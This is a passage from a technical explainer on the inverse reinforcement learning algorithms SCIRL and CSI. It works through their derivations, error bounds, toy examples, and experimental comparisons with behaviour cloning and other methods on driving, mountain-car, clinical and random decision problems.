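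For the trajectory s1, s2, s3 with γ = 0.5, the sums are (1, 0.5, 0.25), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1). If λ is at least 0.2, all three losses are active and θ is proportional to the total of the sums, (1, 1.5, 1.75). This reward makes "always right" optimal. Whenever all the losses are active, a visit at step k of a trajectory adds (1−γ^k)/(1−γ) to the state's weight, up to a common factor. At γ = 0.9, this is 1 for the first state, 6.5 for the tenth and 8.8 for the twentieth. The amount is larger for later states because they appear in the sums of all the states before them.

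If λ is at most 1/9, the minimum is (1, 1, 2), which is the true reward plus 1 in every state. This apparent success depends on where the recording stopped. The sum for the last state contains only one term, so only that state's own weight can satisfy its margin. If the recording had ended in s2, the weights would have been proportional to (1, 1.5, 0) with a large penalty and equal to (1, 2, 0) with a small one. Under either reward, an agent in s2 turns back to s1.

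The virtual state rules out negative weights because it has no features. If the lost step instead counted the features of the state where the agent is held up, the expert's lead over other actions would be θ·((1−γ)m_i − φ(s_i)), which compares the expert's future with the present. With exact feature expectations, the vectors in parentheses sum to (−0.5, −0.25, 0.75) over the three states, so training would start by lowering the weights of the states the expert passes through and raising the weight of the state it is heading for.

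### When rewarding visited states misleads

The shortcut works best when the expert avoids bad states and either spends the recording in good states or ends it in one. All unvisited states get a reward of zero, so an agent that optimises the reward can't distinguish a crash from a safe stretch of road that the expert happened to miss. The inability to give a collision a negative weight isn't a problem in itself, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies of an endless task unchanged.

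Waiting causes a different error. If moving right from s2 succeeds only one time in three and otherwise leaves the agent in s2, a typical recording is s1, s2, s2, s2, s3. With all losses active, the weights are proportional to (1, 5.1, 1.9), so s2 gets more than twice the weight of s3, although the true reward of s2 is zero. An agent that optimises these weights steps back from s3 to s2 whenever it can. Two more recorded steps in s3 would raise its weight to 5.9 and make the expert's policy optimal again, even though the expert's behaviour and goal would be the same.

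Tasks that end at a goal need similar care. If no state has a negative reward and rewards stop when the episode ends, an agent may collect more reward by delaying its arrival at the goal.

### Highway driving

Klein and colleagues first tested the shortcut on a simulated three-lane highway with random traffic, where the car can also leave the road on either side. The car can move left or right, accelerate, slow down or make no change. A state combines 9 horizontal positions of the car, 3 horizontal and 9 vertical positions of the nearest other car, and 3 speeds, which makes 729 states with one indicator feature each. The expert's reward favours speed and penalises leaving the road, with a larger penalty for collisions. In the thesis version, Klein sets the reward to 1 for full speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision.

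The expert supplied n trajectories of n steps from random starting states, with n between 3 and 20, so SCIRL received between 9 and 400 transitions. The discount factor was 0.9, and the group repeated each experiment 50 times. They measured the average value of the resulting policy under the expert's true reward, giving every state equal weight, and compared SCIRL with

- a plain large-margin classifier trained on the same data, with a separate copy of the features for each action;
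- the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, run for 70 iterations with exact calculations from the model;
- a policy that was optimal for a randomly drawn reward.

After about a hundred transitions, SCIRL matched the projection method, and both came close to the expert. The plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was roughly a hundred times faster than the 70 iterations of the projection method.

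The classifier was unlikely to do well on this measure. No feature is shared between states, and 400 transitions cover at most 400 of the 729 states, so the classifier gives every action the same score in the rest. SCIRL's reward is also zero in unvisited states, but the comparison uses a policy that is optimal for that reward. In the thesis, Klein computes such policies on the highway by dynamic programming, using the known transition probabilities. A planner with these probabilities can find a way from an unvisited state back to one the expert preferred, but the classifier has no access to them.

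Planning alone does not explain the result, since the random reward's policy was also optimal for its reward and served as the lower baseline. Klein and colleagues point out that this baseline is not always so weak, because in an earlier version of the task the features were so informative that random positive weights produced acceptable driving. A tougher baseline would give a reward of 1 for each state the expert visited and 0 elsewhere. The comparison does not include it, although the derivation above suggests that SCIRL with the shortcut computes something similar, with extra weight on frequent and late visits. Such a reward is sensible on the highway because a good driver soon leaves a bad starting position, so the bad states appear early in the recordings and gain little weight.

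Klein repeated the highway test 100 times for the thesis and added relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Boularias, Kober and Peters published in 2011. This earlier method needs trajectories from a policy other than the expert's, so Klein gave it 100 random walks of ten steps. SCIRL still scored slightly higher without using the random walks, and both methods scored well above the classifier. The group's other algorithm, CSI, later did slightly better than SCIRL on the highway test.

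### Mountain car

In the mountain-car problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a slope that is too steep for its engine, so the driver must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A state consists of the car's position and velocity, and Klein describes it with a 7-by-7 grid of overlapping bell-shaped features plus a constant. Neighbouring states therefore share features, unlike in the highway problem.

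Every demonstration began far from the goal, with the car at rest or moving away from the goal. From there the expert never passes through states where the car is near the goal but rolling backwards, so one quarter of the state space is missing from the data. Klein collected 10, 30, 100 or 300 samples, cutting the last trajectory short to get the exact number. The two smaller sets usually contained no complete run to the goal. The test started the car anywhere in the state space, including the missing quarter, and counted the steps to the goal, up to 300.

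With 30 samples, SCIRL did better than the classifier or relative-entropy learning did with any amount of data. Once the recordings included a complete run, its policy was almost as good as the expert's. The classifier was a support vector machine, which Klein chose because it did slightly better than the large-margin classifier. Relative-entropy learning's results were much closer to this classifier's than to SCIRL's, even though Klein gave it 1,000 additional random trajectories of five steps each.

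Klein also used these random trajectories to optimise both recovered rewards with least-squares policy iteration, a standard method. SCIRL's policy therefore depended on the random trajectories, although its reward came from expert data alone. This weakens the comparison with the classifier, which had no information about how the car moves in the missing quarter. The comparison with relative-entropy learning is fairer and gives better evidence for SCIRL's reward, because Klein optimised both rewards with the same method and the same extra data.

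Still, mountain car suits the shortcut unusually well. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and a complete run ends at the goal, where the shortcut adds the most weight per visit. This may be why a complete run made such a difference. The bell-shaped features are all positive, so the weights cannot be negative here either. The objective depends on the action labels only if the reward features also depend on the action.

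### Optimising the reward without extra data

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, tested SCIRL under stricter conditions. They recorded between 1 and 1,000 episodes from a trained expert on mountain car and two other control tasks, then used no further data or simulator for learning, even to optimise the reward. SCIRL performed worse than a network trained to imitate the expert. They found SCIRL's training unreliable and its heuristic hard to tune.

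Lee and colleagues also applied SCIRL to hospital records of 17,898 patients with sepsis, where the task was to predict which of five dose levels of a blood-pressure drug the clinicians chose. SCIRL's policy matched the clinicians' choices 36% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 79% for Lee and colleagues' own method. Their imitation network had already matched 80% of the choices before they estimated a reward, so estimating one did not improve the prediction of actions, even with their method.

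These results don't directly contradict Klein's. Lee and colleagues estimated feature expectations with least-squares temporal differences rather than sums along the trajectory, and they attribute much of SCIRL's trouble to that method's sensitivity to narrow data. A poor policy could also come from the optimisation, since expert-only data provide as little information about untried actions at that stage as they do for estimating μ.

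Klein treats optimising the reward as a separate problem that depends on the application, but the reward's usefulness can depend on whether it can be optimised. At a summer workshop in 2012, Klein and two colleagues learned a reward with SCIRL for controlling a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface. They ran out of time to collect the data needed to optimise the reward, so they could not find out whether it was any good.

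## CSI: a classifier followed by a regression

*A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) presents the group's other algorithm, CSI (cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning). CSI splits the problem into two supervised tasks, using classification to produce scores and regression to turn the scores into a reward. Neither task involves solving a decision problem. Unlike SCIRL, CSI requires neither an estimate of the expert's feature expectation before training nor a classifier whose scores are linear in that estimate.

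### The inverse Bellman step

The Bellman equation computes Q-values from a reward, but one can also solve it for the reward. If Q is the optimal Q-function for a reward R, then

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

so the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the next state. CSI replaces the unknown Q with the classifier's score q. With m(s) for the highest score in state s, this defines the classifier's reward,

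R_C(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ · E[m(s′)].

The expectation depends on the transition probabilities, which the analyst may not know. A non-expert transition (s_i, a_i, s_i′) provides one sample:

r̂_i = q(s_i, a_i) − γ · m(s_i′).

The algorithm is as follows.

1. Train a score-based classifier on the expert's decisions.
2. Compute r̂_i for every non-expert transition.
3. Fit a regression that predicts r̂_i from (s_i, a_i).
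4. Output the fitted function R̂ as the reward.

The non-expert transitions can come from a random policy. To estimate feature expectations from such data, LSTD-μ also needed the expert's action in every next state. CSI uses the classifier's choice of action instead, so it doesn't need to query the expert again.

The regression averages out the randomness of transitions and extends the reward to state-action pairs missing from the data. Suppose the classifier's scores equal the true Q-values of the three-state line, but moving right from s2 leads to s3 only nine times in ten and otherwise to s1. The sample r̂ is then 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0 in nine cases and 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 in the tenth. The classifier's reward is the average, 0.075, and least-squares regression converges to it. Klein allows any regression method, but the choice matters when transitions are random. Support vector regression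 penalises absolute errors beyond a tolerance, so its estimate would be near 0, the more common value.

The regression in CSI estimates the reward, and no step of the algorithm estimates transition probabilities. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) incorrectly describes the regression as a way to estimate the transition model.

### Why the scores are optimal values

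Moving the last term of R_C to the other side gives

q(s, a) = R_C(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of q(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-function under the reward R_C, and it has only one bounded solution. If the largest difference between two bounded solutions were d, the equation would limit that difference to γd, which is possible only if d is zero. The score q is therefore the optimal Q-function for R_C. The classifier picks the action with the highest score, so its policy is optimal for R_C.

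This argument doesn't require the scores to be linear or accurate. A classifier trained on random labels would also produce a reward that makes its own policy optimal. Accuracy affects only whether that policy resembles the expert's.

One can also rewrite the classifier's reward as

R_C(s, a) = [q(s, a) − m(s)] + m(s) − γ · E[m(s′)].

The bracket is the difference between an action's score and the best score in the same state. The remaining terms are potential-based shaping of the form Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), with m as Φ. Shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, so an agent that optimizes R_C under the dynamics used to compute it will follow the classifier's policy, apart from ties. If CSI does better than its classifier in that environment, the improvement must come from a difference between R̂ and R_C.

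The shaping terms do change the numbers that the regression has to fit. Training the classifier leaves the general level of the scores in each state largely undetermined, as the first section showed, and CSI passes that level on to the reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a similar sequence of steps that estimates a correction to the values in each state before it extracts the reward.

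### The three-state line

Take the scores that bring the large-margin loss to zero, 1 for right and 0 for left in every state. The highest score is 1 everywhere, so with γ = 0.5 the inverse Bellman step gives

- 1 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 for going right;
- 0 − 0.5 · 1 = −0.5 for going left.

An agent that always goes right receives a reward of 0.5 at every step, so its discounted return is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, which equals the score of right. Going left once and then right forever gives a return of −0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0, which equals the score of left. The scores are therefore the optimal Q-values for this reward.

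The reward is the same in all three states. It makes the expert optimal, and optimising it reproduces the expert, so it passes both tests of a recovered reward, but it only encodes the rule "go right". SCIRL's reward on the same line was at least highest in s3.

The inverse Bellman step doesn't cause this. If the scores are the true Q-values from the first section, it gives 0 for both actions in s1 and s2 and 1 for both in s3, which is the true reward.

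| State | r̂(left), r̂(right) from scores 0 and 1 | r̂(left), r̂(right) from the true Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| s2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| s3 | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Training the classifier does not favour the true Q-values. The true Q-values multiplied by four also bring the loss to zero, but they require much larger weights than scores like 1 and 0, so a weight penalty favours the smaller scores. With a separate weight for each state and action, a small penalty would lead to scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and to rewards of 0.25 and −0.75. These rewards differ from 0.5 and −0.5 only by a constant.

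Limiting the regression to state features, as SCIRL does, would not recover s3 either. With equal numbers of left and right transitions, least squares would average 0.5 and −0.5 in each state and return the zero reward. The regression needs features that include the action, as in Klein's implementation, but such features also allow a reward that only marks which actions the expert chose.

### The bound on the expert's shortfall

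As with SCIRL, the theorem for CSI concerns how far the expert falls short of optimal under the recovered reward. Bilal Piot, another doctoral student in the group, proved it before the theorem for SCIRL, whose proof drew on this one. In the notation of SCIRL's theorem, with R̂ now the reward that CSI returns,

0 ≤ E[V*(s) − V_E(s)] ≤ ( ε_C Δq + ε_R (1 + C) ) / (1−γ),

where the expectation and the classification error ε_C again refer to the expert's stationary distribution ρ_E.

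The score range Δq is the largest difference between the highest and lowest scores in any one state. Adding the same number to all the scores in a state does not change Δq. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number multiplies Δq and the rewards by that number.

The regression error ε_R measures the difference between R̂ and R_C. A policy's error is the absolute difference between the two rewards for its actions, averaged over the expert's state distribution ρ_E, and ε_R is the largest such error over all policies. Since a policy can choose its action separately in each state, ε_R equals the largest absolute difference over all actions in each state, averaged over ρ_E.

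The concentration coefficient C has the same formula as SCIRL's C_f, except that the ratios c(t) are computed for an optimal policy for R̂ instead of the worst sequence of policies. If that policy is the expert's, C is 1.

When the regression is exact everywhere, the bound reduces to ε_C Δq/(1−γ). A policy loses at most Δq per step relative to the best action, so no policy can fall short of optimal under R_C by more than Δq/(1−γ). A classification error of 1% therefore limits the expert's shortfall to 1% of that maximum, whatever the discount factor. With scores of 1 and 0, the expert loses exactly 1 each time it disagrees with the classifier, so its shortfall equals this limit, which is the classification error divided by 1−γ.

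Klein also states a corollary that if both errors are zero and the expert spends a positive share of its time in every state, the expert's policy is the unique optimal policy for R̂. As with SCIRL's corollary, this holds only if no other action has the same score as the expert's.

### The proof

Let π̂ be an optimal policy for R̂, and write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward R. The proof splits the expert's shortfall into three parts:

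V(π̂, R̂) − V(π_E, R̂) = [V(π̂, R̂) − V(π̂, R_C)] + [V(π̂, R_C) − V(π_E, R_C)] + [V(π_E, R_C) − V(π_E, R̂)].

The first and third brackets each evaluate one policy under two rewards, so they contain only regression error. Each is the discounted sum of the differences between the two rewards along the policy's path. If the expert starts from ρ_E, its state distribution stays ρ_E, so each step contributes at most ε_R before discounting, and the third bracket averages at most ε_R/(1−γ). An agent following π̂ may drift to states the expert rarely visits. After t steps, its probability of being in a state is at most c(t) times that state's probability under ρ_E, so the first bracket is bounded by Cε_R/(1−γ).

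The second bracket uses the exact reward R_C, for which the classifier's policy π_C is optimal, so replacing π̂ with π_C cannot make the bracket smaller. Under R_C, the value of π_C in state s is the state's highest score, m(s). The remaining step is to compare this with the expert's value.

For this comparison, Klein introduces a reward that uses the expert's next action instead of the classifier's:

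R̄(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ · E[q(s′, π_E(s′))].

Under R̄, the value of the expert's policy in state s is q(s, π_E(s)). This equals m(s) where the expert and the classifier agree and is at most Δq lower where they disagree, so on average it is at most ε_C Δq below m(s).

The expert's value under R̄ still has to be converted into its value under R_C. For the expert's action, the two rewards differ by γ times the expected difference between m(s′) and q(s′, π_E(s′)) in the next state. The next states of an expert distributed according to ρ_E also follow ρ_E, so this averages at most γε_C Δq per step, or γε_C Δq/(1−γ) over the whole path. The second bracket is therefore at most

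ε_C Δq + γε_C Δq/(1−γ) = ε_C Δq/(1−γ),

and adding the bounds for the three brackets gives the theorem.

### Comparison with SCIRL's bound

SCIRL's bound was C_f/(1−γ) · ( ε̄_Q + 2γ ε_C ‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ) ). Both bounds combine a classification error with a second error.

| | SCIRL | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Second error | ε̄_Q, from estimating the feature expectation | ε_R, from the regression |
| Cost of a classification mistake | at most 2γ‖R̂‖∞/(1−γ) | at most Δq |
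| Concentration coefficient | C_f, for the worst sequence of policies | C, for an optimal policy under R̂ |
| Errors that the coefficient multiplies | both | the regression error only |

Klein considers ε_R easier to control than ε̄_Q because regression is a standard problem with many good methods. However, a regression usually minimises error on its training transitions, which here come from a policy other than the expert's, while ε_R covers every action in the expert's states, weighted by the expert's distribution. If the training transitions seldom include the expert's states, the regression can fit them well and still have a large ε_R.

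The symbol ε_C also denotes the errors of two different classifiers. In SCIRL, the features already contain what the expert would encounter after each action. CSI's classifier compares actions using whatever features the analyst provides, and Klein calls this step "myopic" because the dynamics enter only afterwards. CSI's classification error could be higher than SCIRL's if the choice of action depends on distant consequences that the features don't reflect, but it could also be lower because the analyst may use a more flexible classifier.

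Klein warns that Δq may contain a factor of 1/(1−γ), in which case the constants are of the same kind as SCIRL's. Whether it does depends on the classifier's scores. If the score is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state, R_C is 1−γ for the expert's action and −γ for the others. At γ = 0.99, the largest absolute reward is 0.99 and Δq is 1, so a classification error of 1% with exact regression gives a bound of 1, or about 1.01 times the largest reward. SCIRL's bound for the same error was 198 times the largest reward, even with C_f = 1. But Δq can in principle be as large as 2‖R_C‖∞/(1−γ), and near that limit CSI's bound would be no more informative than SCIRL's.

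The smaller coefficient C is partly due to the proof, since Piot, Geist and Pietquin's version of SCIRL's theorem has a coefficient of the same kind. To get a bound before solving the decision problem for R̂, an analyst can use the largest coefficient for any single policy, which is still no larger than C_f.

The coefficient's position matters more. In CSI, it does not multiply the classification error, because q is the optimal Q-function for R_C, so the expert's losses can be summed along its own path. On the three-state line with 10% slips, suppose the classifier errs only in s1, where the expert spends 1/91 of its time. With exact regression, CSI's bound is then 2Δq/91, about 1% of the most any policy could lose under R_C. In the same situation, with an exact feature expectation, SCIRL's bound was almost a quarter of its trivial limit.

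Without slips, the expert eventually stays in s3 forever. SCIRL's theorem allowed a reward of 5 in s1 that made the expert suboptimal even though both error terms were zero. This cannot happen with CSI if the regression is exact everywhere. Suppose a classifier trained only on s3 gives "right" the higher score in s3 but gives "left" the higher score in s1 and s2. From s3, the expert's value under R_C is the highest score in s3, which is also the optimal value.

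CSI's reward would still be poor in this case. An agent that optimises it from s1 or s2 repeats the classifier's mistakes and goes left, which earns nothing under the true reward, while the expert's policy is worth 0.5 and 1 in those states. The first test misses this because it only checks that the expert is near-optimal under the recovered reward, but the second detects it by optimising that reward and evaluating the resulting policy under the true one.

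### Expert-only data

If every recorded action is the expert's, step 2 of the algorithm produces r̂ only for the expert's choices. A regression fitted only to those values has no data on the other actions, so it could give them equal or higher rewards. For example, it might predict 0.5 for both directions in every state of the line, which fits the recorded data perfectly but makes every policy optimal.

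The expert-only variant of CSI adds artificial examples to the regression. For every recorded state and every action the expert did not take there, the target is

r̂_min = (the lowest r̂ among the expert's transitions) − 1.

With five possible actions, 400 recorded decisions give 400 computed targets and 1,600 artificial ones. Klein justifies the rule by analogy with earlier algorithms that require the expert's choice to beat the alternatives by a margin. The theorem does not cover this variant, because the added targets do not come from the inverse Bellman step.

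On the three-state line with scores of 1 and 0, the expert's transitions all give r̂ = 0.5, so the rule assigns left −0.5 in every state, exactly the reward that non-expert transitions would give. With the true Q-values as scores, the expert's transitions give 0, 0 and 1, and left receives −1 in every state, although its true reward is 0 in s1 and s2 and 1 in s3. "Always right" is still optimal, but an untried action now has a low reward wherever it leads.

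The rule doesn't guarantee in general that the expert is optimal. It compares immediate rewards, and a deviation that lowers the immediate reward by a little more than 1 may lead sooner to states where the expert's actions have much higher rewards. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest r̂ on the expert's transitions. If the regression fits all its targets and the agent stays within the recorded states, a deviation lowers the immediate reward by at least 1 and later gains at most γD/(1−γ). The expert is then certainly optimal if D is below (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9. Above that limit, whether the expert is optimal depends on where the actions lead.

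Subtracting 1 also makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. The value 1 suits a classifier trained with a margin of 1. If all the scores were multiplied by 100, the classifier would predict the same actions, but the penalty on untried actions would be small compared with the other differences in reward.

SCIRL and CSI can both work from expert data alone. With state features, SCIRL's shortcut makes the action labels irrelevant and rewards the states on the expert's path. CSI uses the labels both to train the classifier and to decide which actions receive the low target.

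### Mountain car and highway driving

Klein tested only the variant that uses expert data alone, repeating the mountain-car and highway experiments described for SCIRL with the same performance measures. CSI and SCIRL learned their rewards from the expert's data, while relative-entropy learning again received additional random transitions.

On mountain car, CSI combined a support vector machine with support vector regression, both from a standard software library and with little or no tuning. On highway, it used the large-margin classifier and least-squares regression. Klein tested whether the averages for CSI and SCIRL differed, taking p-values below 0.01 as evidence that they did.

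| Task | Expert samples | p-value, CSI against SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Mountain car | 30 | 0.38 |
| Mountain car | 100 | 0.013 |
| Mountain car | 300 | 0.74 |
| Highway | 9 | 0.30 |
| Highway | 49 | 0.0089 |
| Highway | 100 | 0.0018 |
| Highway | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Highway | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

On mountain car, CSI was clearly better than SCIRL only with 10 samples, where it also did better than relative-entropy learning. From 30 samples on, CSI and SCIRL performed about equally well and close to the expert. The advantage at 10 samples may be partly due to the choice of models, since CSI used a flexible classifier and regression while SCIRL's reward was a weighted sum of 50 fixed features.

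On the highway task, CSI led from 49 samples on, but by a small margin. The curves for CSI, SCIRL and relative-entropy learning were so close that Klein added a magnified plot to separate them. The tiny p-value at 400 samples means the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. Making nine comparisons at a threshold of 0.01 also makes it more likely that at least one difference looks significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by nine would leave three significant differences: mountain car with 10 samples, and highway with 225 and 400.

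### Where the gain over the classifier comes from

In both tasks, CSI's first step was the same classifier that had performed worse than SCIRL in the earlier experiments. After the regression and the optimisation of the reward, CSI performed at least as well as SCIRL. Optimising R_C itself would only have reproduced the classifier's policy, so the improvement must come from the differences between the fitted reward and R_C.

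We can work out one such departure for the highway task, though this calculation is not from Klein. Each state-action pair has its own feature. If the penalty on the weights is small enough for the classifier to meet every margin, the classifier scores the expert's action 0.8 and each of the other four actions −0.2 in every recorded state. In unrecorded states, all scores are zero.

With γ = 0.9, an expert transition between two recorded states has a reward of 0.8 − 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.08. If one action in an unrecorded state leads to a recorded state, its reward under R_C is 0 − 0.9 · 0.8 = −0.72, which cancels the discounted value of the recorded state. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer that action, which is consistent with the classifier's tied scores in the unrecorded state.

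The expert-only regression has no data for this action. If it leaves the weights of missing pairs at zero, as least squares does when it chooses the smallest weights that fit, the reward is 0 instead of −0.72 and no longer cancels the value of the recorded state. A planner with the true transition probabilities then returns to situations the expert demonstrated and follows the expert's example there, unless a deviation earns more reward. On highway, this is a sensible way to drive.

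Under the theorem, this helpful difference is an error. A perfect regression on plentiful non-expert transitions would remove it and return the classifier's policy, including its ties. Klein's experiments don't include that version of CSI, so they don't show whether the expert-only variant performs better than the version the theorem covers.

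## SCIRL against a plain classifier on random decision problems

A recovered reward must be optimised to yield a policy, and on the highway and mountain-car tasks that step used information about the dynamics that the classifier didn't have. Anyone who only wants to imitate the expert might do better to use the classifier alone. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot and colleagues compared the two options by their error bounds and on 100 randomly generated decision problems. The bounds favour the classifier, but in the experiments the better method depended on the kind of reward the expert was optimising.

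### A bound for the plain classifier

Suppose the recorded states come from a distribution ν, and ε_C is the classification error over ν. Write V_E and V_C for the values of the expert's and the classifier's policies under a reward R. Then for every R,

E[V_E(s) − V_C(s)] ≤ 2 C_ν ‖R‖∞ ε_C/(1−γ)²,

where the expectation is over states s from ν. The expert does not have to be optimal for R.

The coefficient C_ν has the same formula as SCIRL's C_f, but its ratios c_ν(t) compare the state probabilities of an agent that starts from ν and follows the expert's policy with those under ν. If ν is the expert's stationary distribution, following the expert's policy leaves ν unchanged, so C_ν is 1.

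The proof starts by letting the expert make one decision and the classifier make the rest. In state s, this changes the classifier's value by Q_C(s, π_E(s)) − V_C(s), where Q_C is the Q-function of the classifier's policy. The change is zero where the expert and classifier agree and at most 2‖R‖∞/(1−γ) where they disagree. As the expert makes two decisions, then three, and so on, the discounted changes along its path add up to V_E − V_C. After t steps, the expert is in a state where they disagree with probability at most c_ν(t)·ε_C. Summing over t gives the theorem.

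The sum follows the expert's path, so the states reached through the classifier's mistakes do not affect the coefficient. SCIRL's proof instead follows an optimal policy for the recovered reward.

A bound in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) has the same form and the same factor of 2/(1−γ)². Xu, Li and Yu (2020) proved in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that this quadratic dependence on 1/(1−γ) is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example has a start state and two absorbing states, which an agent can never leave. Suppose one absorbing state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other −1, and the classifier errs only at the start, by choosing the action that leads to the −1 state. With γ = 0.99, the start state accounts for 1% of the expert's discounted visits, but the mistake lowers the discounted return by 198, and no policy could lose more than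 200.

### Why the comparison of bounds is inconclusive

SCIRL's bound also contains a classification error multiplied by 1/(1−γ)², but it adds an error from estimating the feature expectation. Its concentration coefficient can also exceed 1, even when the states come from the expert's visits. Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors, and that the bounds give no reason to prefer a method that must still solve a decision problem at the end.

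However, the two bounds limit different quantities. The classifier's bound limits how much value its policy loses under any reward, including the expert's true one, while SCIRL's limits how far the expert falls short of optimal under the recovered reward. That shortfall is always zero if the recovered reward is zero everywhere. Geist, who wrote the comparison with two coauthors, acknowledges this difference in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (2016), and adds that the bounds may not be tight and that they ignore any structure in the reward.

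The classifier's theorem can also cover a reward learner, since its proof works for any deterministic policy. If the policy that optimises SCIRL's reward disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε̂ of states, the same formula bounds its loss under the true reward, with ε̂ in place of ε_C. However, SCIRL's theorem does not guarantee that ε̂ is small, because a policy can be almost as good as the expert under the recovered reward and still choose different actions everywhere.

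Later work has improved the guarantees for both cloning and reward learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that when cloning uses the logarithmic loss over whole trajectories, the number of demonstrations it needs does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies is simple enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier guarantees for reward learners were weaker than those for cloning, even though reward learners have access to the decision process and cloning doesn't. They proved that for one family of reward learners, which does not include SCIRL, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories.

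### The random problems

Piot and colleagues used Garnet problems, a family of randomly constructed decision processes. Each problem had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Every action in every state could lead to 2 to 5 next states, which the generator drew at random along with their probabilities. The discount factor was 0.99. Each data set was a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps from an expert following an optimal policy. Each average covers 10,000 runs, from 100 problems with 100 data sets each.

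They compared three learners:

- a large-margin classifier with a separate score for each state and action;
- SCIRL, which received only the expert's trajectory;
- relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps.

Policy iteration, an exact method that uses all the transition probabilities, then found an optimal policy for each of the two recovered rewards. This kept approximate optimisation errors out of the comparison, but it meant that these policies were computed with a complete model that the classifier lacked. Lee and colleagues found that SCIRL did worse than imitation on batch data without such a model.

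The performance score was the expert's value minus the policy's value under the true reward, divided by the expert's value, with all states weighted equally. A score of 0 means the policy is as good as the expert's. Adding a constant to every reward would change the score without changing which policies are optimal, so the score is better for comparing learners on one kind of reward than for comparing one learner across different kinds.

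The classifier's bound is too loose to predict the results. With at most 100 equally weighted states, choosing the wrong action in one makes ε_C at least 1%. At γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 200‖R‖∞, the most any policy could lose.

### Three kinds of true reward

In the first experiment, each state-action pair had its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier did better than both reward learners as the trajectories grew longer.

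In the second, the reward was sparse. At most one state-action pair in 50 had a reward, drawn between 0 and 1, so a problem with 80 states and 5 actions had at most 8 rewarded pairs out of 400. Both reward learners improved, while the classifier did slightly worse than before and had trouble with short trajectories. In a summary, Geist ranks inverse reinforcement learning ahead in this case, particularly the group's own algorithms.

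In the third experiment, each state had a normally distributed reward that was the same for every action. The reward learners had their best results here and beat the classifier, which did worse than it had with sparse rewards.

### How far ahead the expert must look

Piot and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the future influences the expert's choices. When every state-action pair has its own reward, the immediate rewards are already a good guide to which action to take. With five actions, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward earns about 1.16 per step on average, compared with about 0 for one that chooses at random. A wrong action does little harm because similar rewards are available in the next state. When the reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the only reason to prefer one is which states it leads to.

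On the three-state line, the same mistake can lose different amounts of value, depending on the true reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a classifier goes left in s2 but otherwise copies the expert, which always goes right. Starting from s2, the classifier moves back and forth between s2 and s1 forever. It collects about half of the expert's value if the true reward is 1 for going right in any state, but nothing if the true reward is 1 in s3 and 0 elsewhere, because it never reaches s3.

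The harm comes from the classifier repeating its mistake every time it returns to s2. Foster and colleagues use a "recoverability" parameter, the most that a single wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. It is 1 for the first reward on the line and about 2 for the second, while the expert's value from s2 is about 100 in both cases, so a single mistake loses little under either reward.

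Piot and colleagues also suggest that simpler rewards are easier to learn. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) proposes a similar rule, which is to choose between the two approaches by asking whether the reward or the policy describes the behaviour more compactly. In a problem with 80 states and 5 actions, a policy is a list of 80 actions. The first kind of reward takes 400 numbers, the state-only kind takes 80, and the sparse kind takes at most 8 pairs and their values. The rule fits the classifier's success on the first kind. But by the same rule the reward learners should do best on sparse rewards, and they did even better on state-only rewards.

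SCIRL's features may partly explain this. Piot and colleagues define SCIRL for rewards that depend on the state and the action, but they say they ran the original paper's version, where the reward depends only on the state. If they kept those features, SCIRL could not represent the first kind of reward and was ideally suited to the third. The pattern would then partly reflect how well the features match the true reward, rather than how far ahead the expert has to look. An experiment that varied the features and the reward separately could distinguish the two explanations.

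*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) offers some independent evidence that dense rewards are harder to learn. In its tests on similar random problems with varying numbers of rewarded states, an earlier method that explains behaviour through subgoals became drastically worse as rewards became denser. The paper's new method still outperformed the alternatives with dense rewards, though its description of behaviour by subgoals became less efficient. Piot and colleagues had no theoretical proof of why the form of the reward should matter and left this as an open problem.

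### Changed transition probabilities

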